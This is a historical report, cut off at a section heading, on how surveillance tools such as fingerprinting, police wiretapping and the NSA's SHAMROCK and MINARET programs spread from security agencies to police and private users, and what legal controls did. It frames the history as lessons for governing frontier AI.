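# How surveillance technologies spread from security agencies to wider use, and what the record implies for frontier AI

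## How surveillance tools travel from one user to another

Surveillance technologies are tools for watching, overhearing, identifying or tracking people. They include wiretaps, fingerprint files, software that forecasts crime and systems that match faces against a database. In this report, "security agencies" means military, intelligence and federal security bodies, not local police. These agencies built or funded many surveillance tools, or showed that they worked. Local police, private companies and foreign governments now use them too. Diffusion is the spread of a tool from its first users to others through sales, grants, data sharing, staff moves or changes in law.

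Some surveillance tools were developed by security agencies, in war or in secret, and reached city police departments years later. Others began with a business or a police force, and security agencies adopted them afterwards. Where a tool starts affects where a control could work. If it starts inside the military, the legislature can set conditions before it spreads to other users. If it starts as a commercial product, the agencies are one customer among many, and control depends more on the seller's terms and ordinary law. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, also started with companies.

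Diffusion often comes with function creep, the use of a tool or its data for purposes beyond the one that justified it. But either can occur without the other. A police force can buy a military camera and use it only for the purpose it announced, and an office can use a database for new purposes without anyone else gaining access to it.

### Devices, methods and access to data

A device is the easiest to trace, because someone has to build it, ship it and pay for it. A method, such as a way of filing fingerprints or of plotting crimes on a map with pins, can be spread by one person who knows it, and nobody can take it back afterwards. Access to data can spread without new equipment. Ballard (2026), in *Three Pillars of Identity Intelligence*, gives the example of a traveler at a US passport desk. The screening draws on dozens of government databases and on records that airlines and credit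 card companies first assembled to fight fraud. The information that border officers collect then goes to the intelligence agencies.

Rules written for one of these often miss the others. A ban on buying cameras does nothing about a login to someone else's cameras.

### The channels

In *Tyranny Comes Home* (2018), the economists Coyne and Hall describe how methods used abroad return home, which they call the boomerang effect. A government that intervenes in another country faces weaker legal limits there than at home, so it can try out ways of controlling a population. Some of these methods come back through three channels. In the human-capital channel, soldiers learn techniques overseas and take them into police work or private security. In the organizational channel, people with that experience help run institutions at home, and those institutions change. In the physical-capital channel,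 equipment such as drones is put to domestic use.

The first police SWAT (special weapons and tactics) unit is a good example of the skills channel. John Nelson, a Vietnam veteran, helped create it in Los Angeles in 1967. In an essay excerpted on the history site Bunk, the sociologist Julian Go writes that Nelson got the idea by comparing riots in American cities with anticolonial insurgencies and considering how military reconnaissance units could respond to them.

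O'Connor, in a review of *Tyranny Comes Home*, points out that the effect may take anywhere from months to decades to appear. That is probably realistic, but it also makes the theory hard to refute. Over several decades, one can match almost any domestic practice to some earlier war, so the strength of a particular claim depends on the carrier proposed to link the two.

The three channels also do not specify who pays for a transfer, who sells the tool or who permits the transfer. Grants can let a city buy equipment it would not have bought on its own. Data sharing lets a second agency search what the first one collected, as at the passport desk. A change in law can allow a tool to be used immediately or block its use for decades.

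Vendors help spread surveillance tools by looking for new customers. Ross McNutt, an Air Force Academy graduate, invented Angel Fire, a system of plane-mounted cameras that could watch a whole city, for the US war in Iraq. He then founded a company, Persistent Surveillance Systems, and offered the technology to police departments. According to *Laundering Militarization* (Katzenstein 2023), Baltimore police began flying the system in 2016 with private funding, without telling the public, the mayor or the city council. The plane photographed East and West Baltimore, the city's majority-Black areas, every second from 4,000 to 10,000 feet, and analysts could trace people's movements to and from a crime scene without a warrant. Supporters said the company would keep data for only 45 days and would not follow anyone over several days, but neither claim turned out to be entirely true.

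Coyne and Hall's scheme accounts for part of this, since McNutt had both the skills and the equipment. But it took a company to bring them to Baltimore and a private funder to pay for the flights.

### Fingerprinting, from Bengal to Baltimore

Fingerprinting is old enough that we can trace its spread from start to finish. In July 1858 William Herschel, a British official in Bengal, was settling a contract for road materials with a supplier named Rajyadhar Konai. On an impulse he inked Konai's palm and fingers and pressed them onto the back of the document. Herschel (1916) admitted in *The Origin of Finger-Printing* that he only wanted to frighten Konai out of disowning his signature later. He did not yet know that prints were unique or that they lasted, and he spent years collecting them from friends, colleagues and local notables.

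In the early 1860s, when the courts were full of forged leases, Herschel urged the government of Bengal to require fingerprints on rent documents, but it did not do so. Long afterwards, a former secretary to the government told him that courts could not have admitted fingerprints without legislation, and that there would have been no hope of getting such a law quickly.

William Herschel got to test fingerprinting in 1877, when he controlled the criminal courts, the jail, the deeds registry and pension payments at Hooghly, near Calcutta. He began by fingerprinting pensioners, then people registering deeds. He also took prints from offenders at sentencing, so that nobody could hire a substitute to serve the term. This was function creep under one official in little more than a year, and each step looked sensible.

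A fingerprint could confirm that a man was who he claimed to be, but a clerk with thousands of cards had no quick way to find a stranger's among them, which limited the method's use. *History*, Barnes's chapter on fingerprinting published by the US Justice Department, describes how the Bengal police solved this problem. From 1894 their inspector general, Edward Henry, worked on a classification system with Francis Galton, the English scientist who had written the first book on fingerprints. Two Indian officers, Azizul Haque and Hem Chandra Bose, helped to develop the system, but it was named after Henry alone. The government of India had two reviewers compare it with the rival method, a set of eleven body measurements devised by Alphonse Bertillon of the Paris police. They preferred fingerprints because they were simpler, cheaper, faster and more certain, and because a central office could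 do all the skilled work. In 1897 India adopted fingerprints as its only method of identifying prisoners.

England adopted the fingerprint system next, after a committee recommended it in December 1900, and Henry later headed London's Metropolitan Police. *Imprint of the Raj* (Sengoopta, 2003), a history of fingerprinting's colonial origins, opens with the first British criminal trial to use the technique, in 1902.

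Fingerprinting's spread from Britain to the United States owed a good deal to luck. Scotland Yard sent a party to the 1904 World's Fair in St. Louis to guard Queen Victoria's jewels, and John Ferrier, a member of the party, taught classes on fingerprinting. Mary Holland, who ran a detective agency in Chicago and whose husband published a magazine for police officials, studied with him for almost eight months. By Ballard's account, she then passed Scotland Yard's tests in London and promoted the method across the United States. Baltimore's police sent the head of their identification bureau to learn from Ferrier, and a newspaper report reproduced by the Baltimore Police Museum dates the start of fingerprinting there to December 7, 1904.

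Ferrier also helped begin fingerprinting every inmate of the federal prison at Leavenworth, Kansas, that October. In 1924 the Justice Department combined the Leavenworth cards with a national police file, 810,188 records in all, to create its Identification Division. By then an Illinois court had accepted expert fingerprint testimony in a murder appeal, the first American appellate ruling on the point.

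Fingerprinting spread mainly through people who had the skills to use it. Organizations mattered almost as much, because a print from an unknown person is of little use without a central office to search for it. Equipment mattered little, since the Baltimore police needed only printer's ink, a piece of glass and white paper. That simplicity is a large part of why fingerprints replaced Bertillon's measurements, which required long training. Police forces copied Bertillon's system so badly that by 1906 there was no hope of making their records compatible across borders.

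Fingerprinting also developed outside the line from Bengal to Baltimore. Henry Faulds, a Scottish medical missionary in Japan, proposed in *Nature* in 1880 that prints from crime scenes be used to identify criminals. Juan Vucetich, a police statistician in Argentina, began fingerprinting criminals in 1891 using his own classification, and an inspector he had trained solved a murder with a bloody thumbprint the next year. New York's civil service commission started fingerprinting applicants in 1902 to catch impostors sitting tests for other people. By 1903, New York State was fingerprinting its prisoners, also with its own classification. All of this came before the fair, so Ferrier's classes don't explain how Americans got the idea of fingerprinting, only how Scotland Yard's version reached many American police forces.

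### The Philippines and American policing

In *Policing America's Empire* (2009), the historian Alfred McCoy argues that the American colonial regime in the Philippines, which US forces occupied from 1898, built police and intelligence units more modern than any in the United States. These units wore down the Filipino revolutionary movement with firepower, surveillance and incriminating information. During the First World War, people and policies brought these techniques back to the United States, where the techniques helped shape a federal security apparatus that relied on private informers as well as officials. Versions of that arrangement lasted for about fifty years.

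McCoy's best case is Ralph Van Deman, an Army officer who had compiled files on prominent Filipinos in Manila and took charge of the Army's new military intelligence section in 1917. The dates fit poorly with a simple account in which colonial methods came home with the people who had used them. Van Deman returned in 1902 and spent years failing to interest his superiors in intelligence work. His skills were available all that time, but the Army had little demand for them until the war with Germany.

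Kramer (2011) reviewed *Policing America's Empire* in the *American Historical Review*. He admired the book and found the Van Deman link compelling, but asked, "is technique destiny?" He thought McCoy pressed the evidence too hard in tracing the American Protective League, a wartime body of citizens who investigated their neighbors, to colonial techniques, and in tracing wartime hostility to Germans to colonial ideas about race. That criticism seems right, because a country at war could have produced both without the colonial experience in Manila.

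Go traces the same movement of tools into ordinary police departments and calls it imperial feedback. His central figure is August Vollmer, who fought Filipino guerrillas before becoming police chief of Berkeley, California. Reformers like Vollmer brought home the Army's pin maps and mounted units. In an interview with Steimer (2023), *Imperialism abroad, policing at home fundamentally connected, says researcher*, Go explains the timing by saying that "police militarize when they perceive a racialized threat to order." Berkeley's leading citizens backed Vollmer because they feared Chinese gangsters, and his first campaigns included raids on Chinese gambling houses.

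How far colonial practice shaped policing at home is open to dispute. In a review of Julian Go's *Policing Empires*, Miller finds a direct link in London, where Robert Peel, who founded the Metropolitan Police, and his first two commissioners all had direct experience of Ireland. He calls the link "more of a stretch" for early New York. An anti-immigrant party set up a uniformed force with rifles there in 1844, but within a year voters removed the party and the city had an unarmed police force under local control. Home-grown prejudice explains much of what followed.

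Another objection is that the police may have been partly military from the beginning, which would make their resemblance to the army today weak evidence of any recent transfer between the two. Higate (2025), in a review of *Policing Empires*, complains that Go uses "militarization" as a catch-all for hardware, attitudes and career moves, and that the word implies the police were once free of them. Katzenstein notes that police departments in the southern US grew out of slave patrols and white militias.

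Methods also spread from domestic police to forces abroad. Stuart Schrader's history, which Gilman reviews in *The Chickens of Empire Come Home to Roost*, traces how policing and counterinsurgency methods circulated worldwide, mainly between 1950 and 1975. Its main figure, Byron Engle, came from the Kansas City police. Morefield, in *Beyond boomerang*, concludes from Schrader's work that the usual boomerang accounts miss how policing at home and force abroad shaped each other. Go seems to have moved toward this view. Go and Schrader (2026) stress "mutual connections" among police forces in *Imperial Entanglements of Policing*, a volume they edited together.

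### Telling which way a tool moved

Similarity alone does not show that a tool spread from a security agency. The agency must have had the tool working before the later user did. Something must also connect the two, such as an officer who changed jobs, a contract, a grant or a shared file. The later version should share details that an independent inventor would be unlikely to come up with, such as a classification scheme. It also helps to know what the later user would have done otherwise, because an agency's example makes little difference if a commercial version is already on sale. The Van Deman case meets most of these criteria, but the American Protective League case does not, at least on the evidence Kramer weighed.

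Vucetich designed his own fingerprint filing system, but he built it on an existing idea. He had studied Galton's research, and Galton had worked partly from prints that Herschel gave him. Without that link, his work would look like separate invention, in which the dates are usually close, the designs differ and no go-between connects the inventors.

Surveillance tools move toward the state often enough that it is worth checking for in every case. Ballard records that American firms pioneered vertical filing in the 1890s and that the federal government adopted it in the early 20th century. Fingerprinting began with a civil magistrate worried about fraud, and the US Navy started taking applicants' prints only in 1907, five years after New York's civil service. Funding is harder to judge, because some crime-prediction software draws on military-funded research, but funding research is a weaker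 link than handing over a working tool.

### Kinds of control

Seven kinds of control recur. Court approval usually means a warrant, which a judge issues before a specific search on evidence of probable cause. Legislation can forbid a practice, permit it on conditions, or make the permission expire on a set date. Internal rules are an agency's own limits on what its staff may collect, keep, search or share. Local approval requires a vote, typically by a city council, before the police acquire or use a tool. A ban prohibits a tool or a particular use of it. Vendor refusal means that a company declines to sell a tool, or sells it only under terms that restrict how the customer may use it. Export control requires a government license before a product goes abroad.

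Each of these controls covers some channels and misses others. Export licensing can stop a shipment of equipment, but it would not have stopped Ferrier, who needed only ink, paper and a classroom. A council that votes on police purchases may never hear of a plane that someone else pays for.

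## Wiretapping spreads to the police and comes under court orders, 1862–1968

Americans have tried most of these controls on wiretapping, the secret interception of messages on a telegraph or telephone line. California banned it in 1862, just after the telegraph reached the West Coast. Other states followed, Congress passed a federal law in 1934, and the Justice Department twice forbade its own agents to tap. None of these measures stopped the police or private tappers for long. In 1968 Congress instead prohibited private tapping and let the police tap with a judge's order.

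### How to tap a line

During the Civil War, a soldier could tap a telegraph line by cutting into the cable and attaching a copper wire with a receiver at the other end, according to The New Republic's review of *The Listeners* (2022), Brian Hochman's history of American wiretapping. Military telegraphers built tapping sets the size of a cigarette case. Telephones were no harder to tap, because the current that carries a call runs along a pair of wires, and a second receiver connected to the same pair picks up both speakers. A tapper could make the connection in a basement or on the street, without going near the telephone.

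The tapper had to find the right pair of wires, and telephone company employees knew which pair it was. Some took bribes for the information. Others helped the police directly, even supplying equipment, according to Fitsanakis (2022), a scholar of intelligence who reviewed Hochman's book. The skill was easy to pass on. A professional tapper wrote in a 1955 magazine article about learning the method from a retired telephone employee and first using it at the age of twelve, to listen to a girl in the neighborhood. Advanced Electronic Security Company, a firm that searches for hidden microphones, reprints the article.

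A wiretap was therefore cheap to set up, but listening took a lot of labor because someone had to sit at the wire and take notes.

### Soldiers, swindlers and detectives

Union and Confederate tappers went behind enemy lines throughout the Civil War to intercept messages and plant false ones. In 1864, Robert E. Lee's signal clerk tapped Ulysses S. Grant's line, but the only useful intelligence the Confederates got was news of a beef shipment.

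Private use began at about the same time. In 1864 the stockbroker D. C. Williams became the first person convicted of wiretapping in the United States. He had listened in on companies' telegraph lines and sold the information to stock traders, as Hochman explains in Smithsonian Magazine's *A Brief History of Surveillance in America*. In 1899 speculators used a tap to send false cotton prices to the New Orleans exchange and made $170,000 from the panic that followed.

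Hochman writes in the journal Post45 that police forces began tapping telephones in the 1890s. New York banned it in 1895, but about twenty years later a state legislative committee found that the police had been tapping lines with the telephone company's cooperation. By 1916 they were tapping hundreds of telephones a year, to catch criminals and to suppress labor activism.

William Burns, a celebrated private detective, was also caught up in that scandal. Critics accused him of helping the police tap a law firm, and he paid a $100 fine. Five years later he became director of the Bureau of Investigation, the forerunner of the FBI, where he approved frequent wiretaps, including one on a US senator. His move brought wiretapping expertise from a private business into a federal agency.

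Employers also used wiretaps heavily. In the 1930s the La Follette committee, a Senate committee on civil liberties, found that corporations had wiretapped labor unions and hired private detectives to spy on them.

Prohibition, the national ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933, made wiretapping a regular tool of federal law enforcement. Bootleggers arranged their shipments by telephone, and some gangs were already tapping police lines when the police began tapping theirs. Fitsanakis agrees with Hochman that Prohibition made the wiretap an official tool, rather than the First World War or the fear of communists that followed it. Agents often listened through the Bell telephone system's central exchange because it was easier than tapping a line directly.

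Wiretapping only partly fits the pattern of tools spreading outward from the state. Armies did use it early and on a large scale, but California had banned it by 1862, and private detectives and corporations were its main users until the 1920s. These histories contain no record of an officer, contract or manual that carried the method from Civil War telegraphers to Prohibition agents. For their best-known case, the agents got the skill by hiring a telephone lineman with long experience of tapping.

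### Olmstead v. United States

That case concerned Roy Olmstead, who smuggled Canadian whisky into Seattle with at least fifty employees and two seagoing ships, and sold $176,000 worth of liquor in a bad month. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), the government caught him by attaching small wires to the telephone lines from his main office and four homes. Agents worked in the basement of the office building and in the streets near the houses, so they never trespassed on the defendants' property. They had no warrant, and a 1909 Washington State law made intercepting telephone messages a misdemeanor. At least six agents listened to eight telephones for nearly five months and typed 775 pages of notes.

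The Fourth Amendment protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches and seizures. The Court held, five to four, that the agents had neither searched nor seized anything (Krouse, 2011, *Eavesdropping on History*). Chief Justice William Howard Taft reasoned that the amendment covers material things, while the agents had only listened. He also thought that people who install a telephone intend to project their voices outside the house. The state law made no difference, because under common law a court could admit evidence however the police had obtained it. Congress could change that rule by statute.

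Justice Louis Brandeis argued in dissent that the amendment protects "the right to be let alone," whatever means the government uses to intrude. He considered tapping worse than opening a letter because it exposed everyone who spoke with the target by phone. He expected that the government would one day be able to reproduce private papers in court without removing them from a drawer. He also objected to letting the government profit from its agents' crimes. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes dissented on this last ground, calling the tapping "dirty business."

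The telephone companies supported the defendants, although their own employees were helping police tap lines. In their brief, the companies pointed out that 28 states already made tapping a crime and warned that such laws would not be enough if courts kept admitting the evidence. That was a good argument, but over the next forty years a rule of evidence proved not to be enough either.

### Section 605 and the word "and"

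At the time of *Olmstead*, the Justice Department officially disapproved of wiretapping. Attorney General Harlan Fiske Stone had prohibited it in 1924, and the Bureau of Investigation's manual listed it among unethical tactics. But the Prohibition agents worked for the Treasury, so the rule did not apply to them until their bureau moved to the Justice Department in 1930. The Church Committee's *Final Report* (1976), from a Senate inquiry into the intelligence agencies, recounts that Attorney General William Mitchell then decided he could not have one bureau that tapped and another that did not. In 1931 he therefore allowed both to tap in important cases with senior approval.

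Under Section 605 of the Communications Act of 1934, nobody could "intercept any communication and divulge or publish" its contents without the sender's permission. In *Nardone v. United States* (1937), the U.S. Supreme Court applied this to federal agents. An investigator had introduced excerpts from 72 tapped conversations at the trial of four alcohol smugglers, and the justices voted seven to two for new trials, as *Time* reported. The government had argued that Congress could hardly have meant to hamper its own agents, according to *Lee v. Florida* (1968). In a second *Nardone* ruling, in 1939, the Court also excluded evidence that investigators had found through leads from a tap.

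The Justice Department took the word "and" to mean that the crime required both interception and disclosure. It argued that an agent who reported a conversation to a superior had not disclosed it, because it stayed inside the government. On this reading, agents could keep tapping as long as nobody used the results in court. Attorney General Robert Jackson told Congress in 1941 that anyone could tap a telephone and act on what they heard "with no risk of penalty."

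Jackson had tried to stop the practice a year earlier, in March 1940, when he banned all wiretapping by the FBI, but the ban lasted only about two months. On May 21 President Franklin Roosevelt sent him a memorandum, which a U.S. Senate hearing record reprints in full. Roosevelt accepted that wiretapping was "almost bound to lead to abuse of civil rights" in ordinary cases, but he was convinced that the Court had not meant its ruling to cover national defense. He authorized Jackson to approve listening devices against people suspected of subversive activities, including suspected spies, and asked him to keep their use to a minimum and, as far as possible, to aliens.

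The FBI then expanded its wiretapping quickly, installing 6 telephone taps in 1940, 304 in 1942 and 519 in 1945. These totals come from Attorney General Edward Levi's draft testimony, which a White House aide circulated as *Levi Testimony* (Duval, 1975). Function creep followed in 1946, when Attorney General Tom Clark asked President Harry Truman to continue the policy and extend it to cases "vitally affecting the domestic security" or in which a life was at risk. Truman signed Clark's one-page letter, which quoted Roosevelt's authorization but left out the sentence about keeping taps to a minimum and to aliens.

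The *Nardone* rulings could restrain investigators only when they wanted to use what they had overheard as evidence at trial. Officers gathering intelligence usually did not, so the rulings had little effect on them.

### What Dash and the Senate found

Section 605 also failed to restrain local police. In 1956 a foundation of the Pennsylvania Bar Association hired Samuel Dash, a former Philadelphia district attorney, to study wiretapping across the country. Dash had defended police wiretapping before Congress a year earlier. His team spent sixteen months in twelve cities, and Dash himself interviewed more than 300 people, most of whom would not go on the record. The study led to a book, *The Eavesdroppers* (1959), and changed his mind about police wiretapping.

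New York had a strict system of court orders, yet Dash found that plainclothes officers there were placing as many as 100 illegal taps a day. Illinois banned tapping, but Chicago's police had a unit of more than 40 officers who worked only on wiretaps. California banned it too, so police in Los Angeles hired freelancers, and more than 60 private detectives in the area advertised illegal tapping in the yellow pages. In Boston and New Orleans the police tapped often, seldom recorded it and kept the evidence out of trials, partly to protect the telephone companies' reputation for privacy. Since 1934 federal prosecutors had brought only one person to trial for wiretapping. These figures rest mainly on anonymous interviews with people in the trade, so the New York number is only a rough indication. Still, the pattern was much the same whether a state banned tapping, licensed it or ignored it.

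Private tapping was also a business. Executives told Dash that they tapped office telephones when they suspected theft or feared a union, and telephone companies did the same on their own lines. Bunk's *When New York City was a Wiretapper's Dream*, an excerpt from Hochman's work, describes an apartment in midtown Manhattan that investigators raided in 1955. Eavesdroppers there had direct lines into six telephone exchanges and could monitor up to a hundred lines at a time. Representatives of the drug company Pfizer had paid more than $60,000 to spy on two competitors through the operation, but most of the tapped lines belonged to private individuals, some of them caught up in divorce cases or blackmail.

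By the time Dash's book appeared, the U.S. Supreme Court had tightened the evidence rule again. *Benanti v. United States* (1957) barred wiretap evidence from federal trials even when state police had acted under state law. The New York police in that case had a judge's permission to tap a bar's telephones. But the ruling did not appear to cover hidden microphones, and the newly invented transistor was making them very small, so the trade in bugs boomed.

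Senator Edward Long of Missouri held a series of hearings on the subject. The Nation's *What Was the Wiretap?* recounts that in 1965 Harold Lipset, a private investigator, appeared before Long's subcommittee with a martini whose fake olive hid a miniature recording device, and played back his own opening statement. In June of that year President Lyndon Johnson ordered federal agencies to stop intercepting telephone calls except in national security investigations. In September the FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, reported that the bureau had stopped using microphones because of congressional and public alarm. Levi's figures largely support this. The FBI installed 106 microphones in 1964, 10 in 1966 and none in 1967, and its telephone taps fell from 260 to 113 over the same three years. These internal rules worked better than most earlier ones, probably because a Senate committee was investigating.

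### Berger and Katz

Two Supreme Court decisions in 1967 changed the constitutional law on eavesdropping. *Berger v. New York* concerned bribery over liquor licenses, in which a state judge had let investigators bug a lawyer's office for 60 days under a New York statute. The Court struck down the statute for several reasons. A judge could approve eavesdropping without knowing which crime the police were investigating or which conversations they wanted. One showing of cause was enough for two months of continuous listening, and the police could get an extension merely by showing that it was "in the public interest." They did not have to stop once they had heard what they were after, notify the target, or report back to the judge on what they had recorded.

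*Katz v. United States*, decided that December, concerned FBI agents who had attached a microphone to the outside of a public telephone booth to record a man passing on gambling information. The Court abandoned *Olmstead* after 39 years and adopted Brandeis's view, holding that the Fourth Amendment's warrant requirement applies to electronic surveillance even when the police do not trespass. It expressly left open what the rule should be in national security cases.

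Together the decisions established that eavesdropping without a warrant was unconstitutional in ordinary criminal cases, and Congress could infer from *Berger* what a valid warrant law would have to contain.

### Title III, step by step

Long wanted to ban wiretapping, and his 1967 bill seemed to have a chance. Attorney General Ramsey Clark supported it, testifying that wiretapping was incompatible with a free society. That summer, riots broke out in American cities. Conservatives led by Senator John McClellan, a segregationist from Arkansas, then put provisions allowing police wiretapping into Title III of the Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act of 1968, a popular bill that few legislators wanted to obstruct.

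Title III lists the crimes that can justify a tap, and a state's police can tap lines under it only if the state has passed its own wiretap law. A senior prosecutor must approve the application before it goes to a judge. The judge must find probable cause to believe that someone is committing, has committed or is about to commit a listed crime, and that the tap will pick up particular conversations about it. The application must also show that ordinary methods have failed, or explain why they would probably fail or be too dangerous.

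An order lasts as long as the investigation needs, up to 30 days. To extend it, the police must make their case again. They must also practice minimization, which means they avoid intercepting conversations unrelated to the order. The judge must ensure that the targets receive notice within 90 days after the tap ends, unless there is good reason to postpone it. In certain emergencies, the police can start a tap without an order if they apply for one within 48 hours.

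If the police break these rules, the target can ask a court to exclude the recordings and anything the police learned from them. Private wiretapping became a federal crime, and victims gained the right to sue. Most of these provisions address a fault that the Court had found in *Berger*. The requirement to show that other methods would fail goes further, since police do not have to show this to search a house.

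### What the Wiretap Report records

Title III also requires public reporting. Judges must report each order they grant and each application they refuse, prosecutors must report the costs and results, and the federal courts' administrative office sends Congress a summary every June. Zuckerman Spaeder, a law firm, notes complaints that the data are late and incomplete but calls the summary the only regular published account.

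Wiretap orders increased fivefold in the years after 1968 but remained rare in the 1970s, when police used them mainly against gambling. The war on drugs led to more orders. *2005 Wiretap Report [AOUSC]* (Hibbitts, 2006) reports 1,773 for 2005, and *Surge in Wiretaps Across the Country* (Courthouse News) reports more than 3,500 for 2013. There were 4,148 in 2015. The number then fell by 58 percent to 1,735 in 2025, slightly below the 2005 total, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*. Federal judges approved 873 of the 2025 orders and state judges 862.

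The number of orders fell from 2,297 in 2024 partly because the Drug Enforcement Administration had cleared a backlog of old cases that year. Its own count fell from 1,157 to 416. Drug crimes were the most serious offense in 51 percent of applications in 2025, compared with 79 percent in 2015.

Judges almost never refuse wiretap applications. Comparitech, a consumer technology site, found that they approved every one in 2019 and turned down only a handful in ten years. The refusal rate alone doesn't show whether judges sign whatever they receive or prosecutors weed out weak applications first, as the law intends and the cost encourages. The average wiretap cost $92,963 in 2025, and one 90-day drug investigation in Michigan cost $2.8 million.

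The results of wiretaps are also hard to judge from a single year's figures. Wiretaps that ended in 2025 had led to 5,633 arrests and 503 convictions by December, but trials take time, and prosecutors reported another 1,217 convictions that year from earlier taps. For 329 of the 1,735 orders, the courts received no data from prosecutors.

### Did the law contain wiretapping or make it normal?

Hochman argues that Title III made wiretapping normal. In the late 1960s, 46 percent of Americans approved of police electronic surveillance with a warrant, and by 1974 nearly 70 percent did. The figures come from different sources, a Gallup poll and a newspaper report, so the size of the shift is uncertain, but organized opposition did fade. Hochman also ties the law to race. McClellan defended it by saying that police could bug a hall where the Black activists Stokely Carmichael and H. Rap Brown were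 meeting. Fitsanakis finds Hochman's broader claim, that racialized policing has shaped American wiretapping since the 1960s, interesting but short of evidence.

The case that the law contained wiretapping rests on a comparison with earlier practice. Judges across New York State approved roughly 120 wiretaps in 2025. If Dash's informants were right, police in New York City alone could once place nearly that many illegal ones in a day. The comparison is imperfect because nobody counts illegal taps now. But police who can get a court order and use the recordings at trial have much less reason to tap without one, and detectives no longer advertise wiretapping in the telephone book. Even Ramsey Clark, who still wanted wiretapping prohibited, told the Church Committee that Title III showed law's potential to protect people.

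Title III seems to have limited police wiretapping while ending most of the argument over whether police should do it at all. The fall in orders since 2015 is weaker evidence of that limit than it appears, because encryption may have made some taps no longer worth the money. In 2025 investigators encountered encryption in 525 wiretaps and failed to break it in 486 of them.

National security wiretaps stayed outside this system. Title III provided that it did not limit the President's constitutional power to protect the country, and senators insisted in debate that they were neither granting nor removing such a power. The FBI kept installing these taps without warrants, including 190 in 1974. FISA, the 1978 law on intelligence surveillance, put them under a secret court, and the Wiretap Report still excludes them.

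## Signals intelligence turns inward and Congress responds, 1945–1978

When Congress left national security surveillance to the President in 1968, the government had been collecting Americans' overseas telegrams for 23 years. The program was a form of signals intelligence, which is intelligence gained by intercepting communications and other electronic signals. The National Security Agency (NSA) had done this work since 1952, when President Truman created it by secret directive to collect foreign intelligence. By 1970 the FBI, the CIA, the Secret Service and the federal drug bureau were sending the NSA the names of Americans.

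### How wartime censorship became SHAMROCK

During the Second World War, censorship law gave the military access to every international telegram, but that access was due to end with the war. The Church Committee's *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans*, published in April 1976, describes how the Army kept it going under the codename SHAMROCK. In August 1945 two Army representatives went to New York to ask the telegraph companies for foreign governments' messages. An ITT official refused. Western Union agreed to cooperate unless the Attorney General ruled the plan illegal. The representatives then returned to ITT and suggested that it would not want to be the only company holding out. ITT's president gave in, and RCA's president was also willing, but both wanted to hear from the Attorney General first.

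The companies' lawyers advised against taking part, and the assurances the executives received in return were weak. The committee could not establish that Attorney General Tom Clark gave any in 1945, though the companies began handing over telegrams within weeks. In December 1947 Defense Secretary James Forrestal told ITT and RCA that they would not face prosecution, but warned that he could not bind his successors. The next June his office asked Congress to relax Section 605, the 1934 ban on disclosing intercepted messages. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the change in a closed session, but some members objected, and Forrestal's representative preferred to drop the bill rather than have senators debate it in public. Forrestal's successor repeated the assurances in 1949, and there is no sign that the companies asked for them again.

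RCA and ITT handed over nearly all their international traffic, while Western Union supplied only certain foreign messages. At first the telegrams came on paper tape and microfilm. Army staff sorted RCA's tapes by hand in an office at the company. Western Union employees ran the microfilm machine, and a courier collected the film at about four in the morning. After a vice president came across the machine in 1968, Western Union's president told employees to find out whose it was. When asked, the courier said he was from the Defense Department and did not know the basis for the arrangement.

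In 1963 RCA began storing its messages on magnetic tape, and ITT followed about two years later. Until then the volume had probably prevented anyone from selecting telegrams by their content. By 1964 the NSA could sort RCA's traffic by computer and pick out messages that contained a particular name. Couriers carried the tapes to NSA headquarters in Maryland and back the same day until 1966, when the CIA rented the agency a copying room in Manhattan disguised as a television tape company. In the program's last two or three years, analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month.

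The program began with foreign governments' coded telegrams, but the NSA could now use it to search for individual Americans without a new agreement with the companies. The companies never asked and were never told whether the NSA was reading their American customers' messages.

### The watch list

NSA analysts used watch lists of words, names and organizations to choose what to read. American names first appeared on them in the early 1960s, when the FBI wanted to know who was dealing with Cuba and the Secret Service wanted warning of threats to the President. In October 1967 the Army's intelligence chief, General William Yarborough, asked the NSA for any sign that foreign governments were influencing American "peace" and "Black Power" groups. A senior NSA official called the request unprecedented. Other agencies soon began sending names, sometimes by telephone.

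| Agency | American names (approximate) | What it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| FBI | 950 | Foreign ties of antiwar and Black activists |
| Secret Service | 180 | Protests that might endanger officials |
| CIA | 30 | Alleged radicals with foreign contacts |
| Defense Intelligence Agency | 20 | Travel to North Vietnam |
| NSA itself | 50–75 | Additions to other agencies' requests, such as the officers of listed groups |
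| Bureau of Narcotics and Dangerous Drugs | 450, on a separate list | Drug trafficking |

The civil disturbance list held about 1,200 American names over six years. Adding the drug list brings the total to roughly 1,650, consistent with the figure of more than 1,600 that Unredacted's *FOIA Request Filed for National Security Agency Watch List* (2013) quotes from the NSA's internal history.

Once a name was on the list, the NSA could collect every message to, from or about that person. Between 1969 and 1973 it sent the agencies about 2,000 reports from the civil disturbance list, and it estimated that a tenth of them came from communications between two Americans. It had already destroyed the earlier reports. The drug list produced about 1,900 more. The Church Committee found that most of the intercepted messages were private and personal, or dealt with rallies that were public knowledge.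 One discussed a peace concert, and another was a reporter's dispatch from Southeast Asia to a magazine in New York.

Yarborough had wanted to know whether the protesters had foreign support, and the committee found no evidence of significant support. An FBI official testified that his bureau got "very little in the way of good product" from the names it supplied. General Lew Allen, the NSA's director, said the monitoring had helped prevent a major terrorist act and stopped some large drug shipments. They could both be right, because the lists covered terrorism and drugs as well as protest.

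In July 1969 the NSA gave the program a charter and the name MINARET. Its reports on Americans now carried no serial number or mention of the NSA, and the agency asked some recipients to destroy or return them within two weeks. According to the internal history that Unredacted quotes, the NSA designed the reports to look like they came from human informants. The NSA told the committee it was protecting its sources and Americans' privacy. The committee thought the agency was also hiding work outside its mission. That seems likely, since even the NSA's most sensitive foreign intelligence did not get this treatment.

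The drug bureau's case shows most clearly what the agencies gained. In 1970 its agents believed that dealers were using telephone booths in Grand Central Station to arrange shipments to New York. The bureau decided that it could not legally tap the booths, so it asked the NSA to listen to the international circuit that carried the calls. That circuit also carried calls from all over the United States, so the NSA could hear far more than a wiretap on the booths would have picked up. The bureau sent the NSA a memorandum and a list of names and received reports in return, without needing its own receiver or a judge's approval.

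The NSA kept the intercept stations and the telegraph tapes, but access to the data they produced spread to at least half a dozen agencies. In 1970 the heads of the intelligence agencies discussed letting the FBI take over SHAMROCK to learn more about domestic unrest, but the bureau did not want the responsibility.

### The FBI and Martin Luther King Jr.

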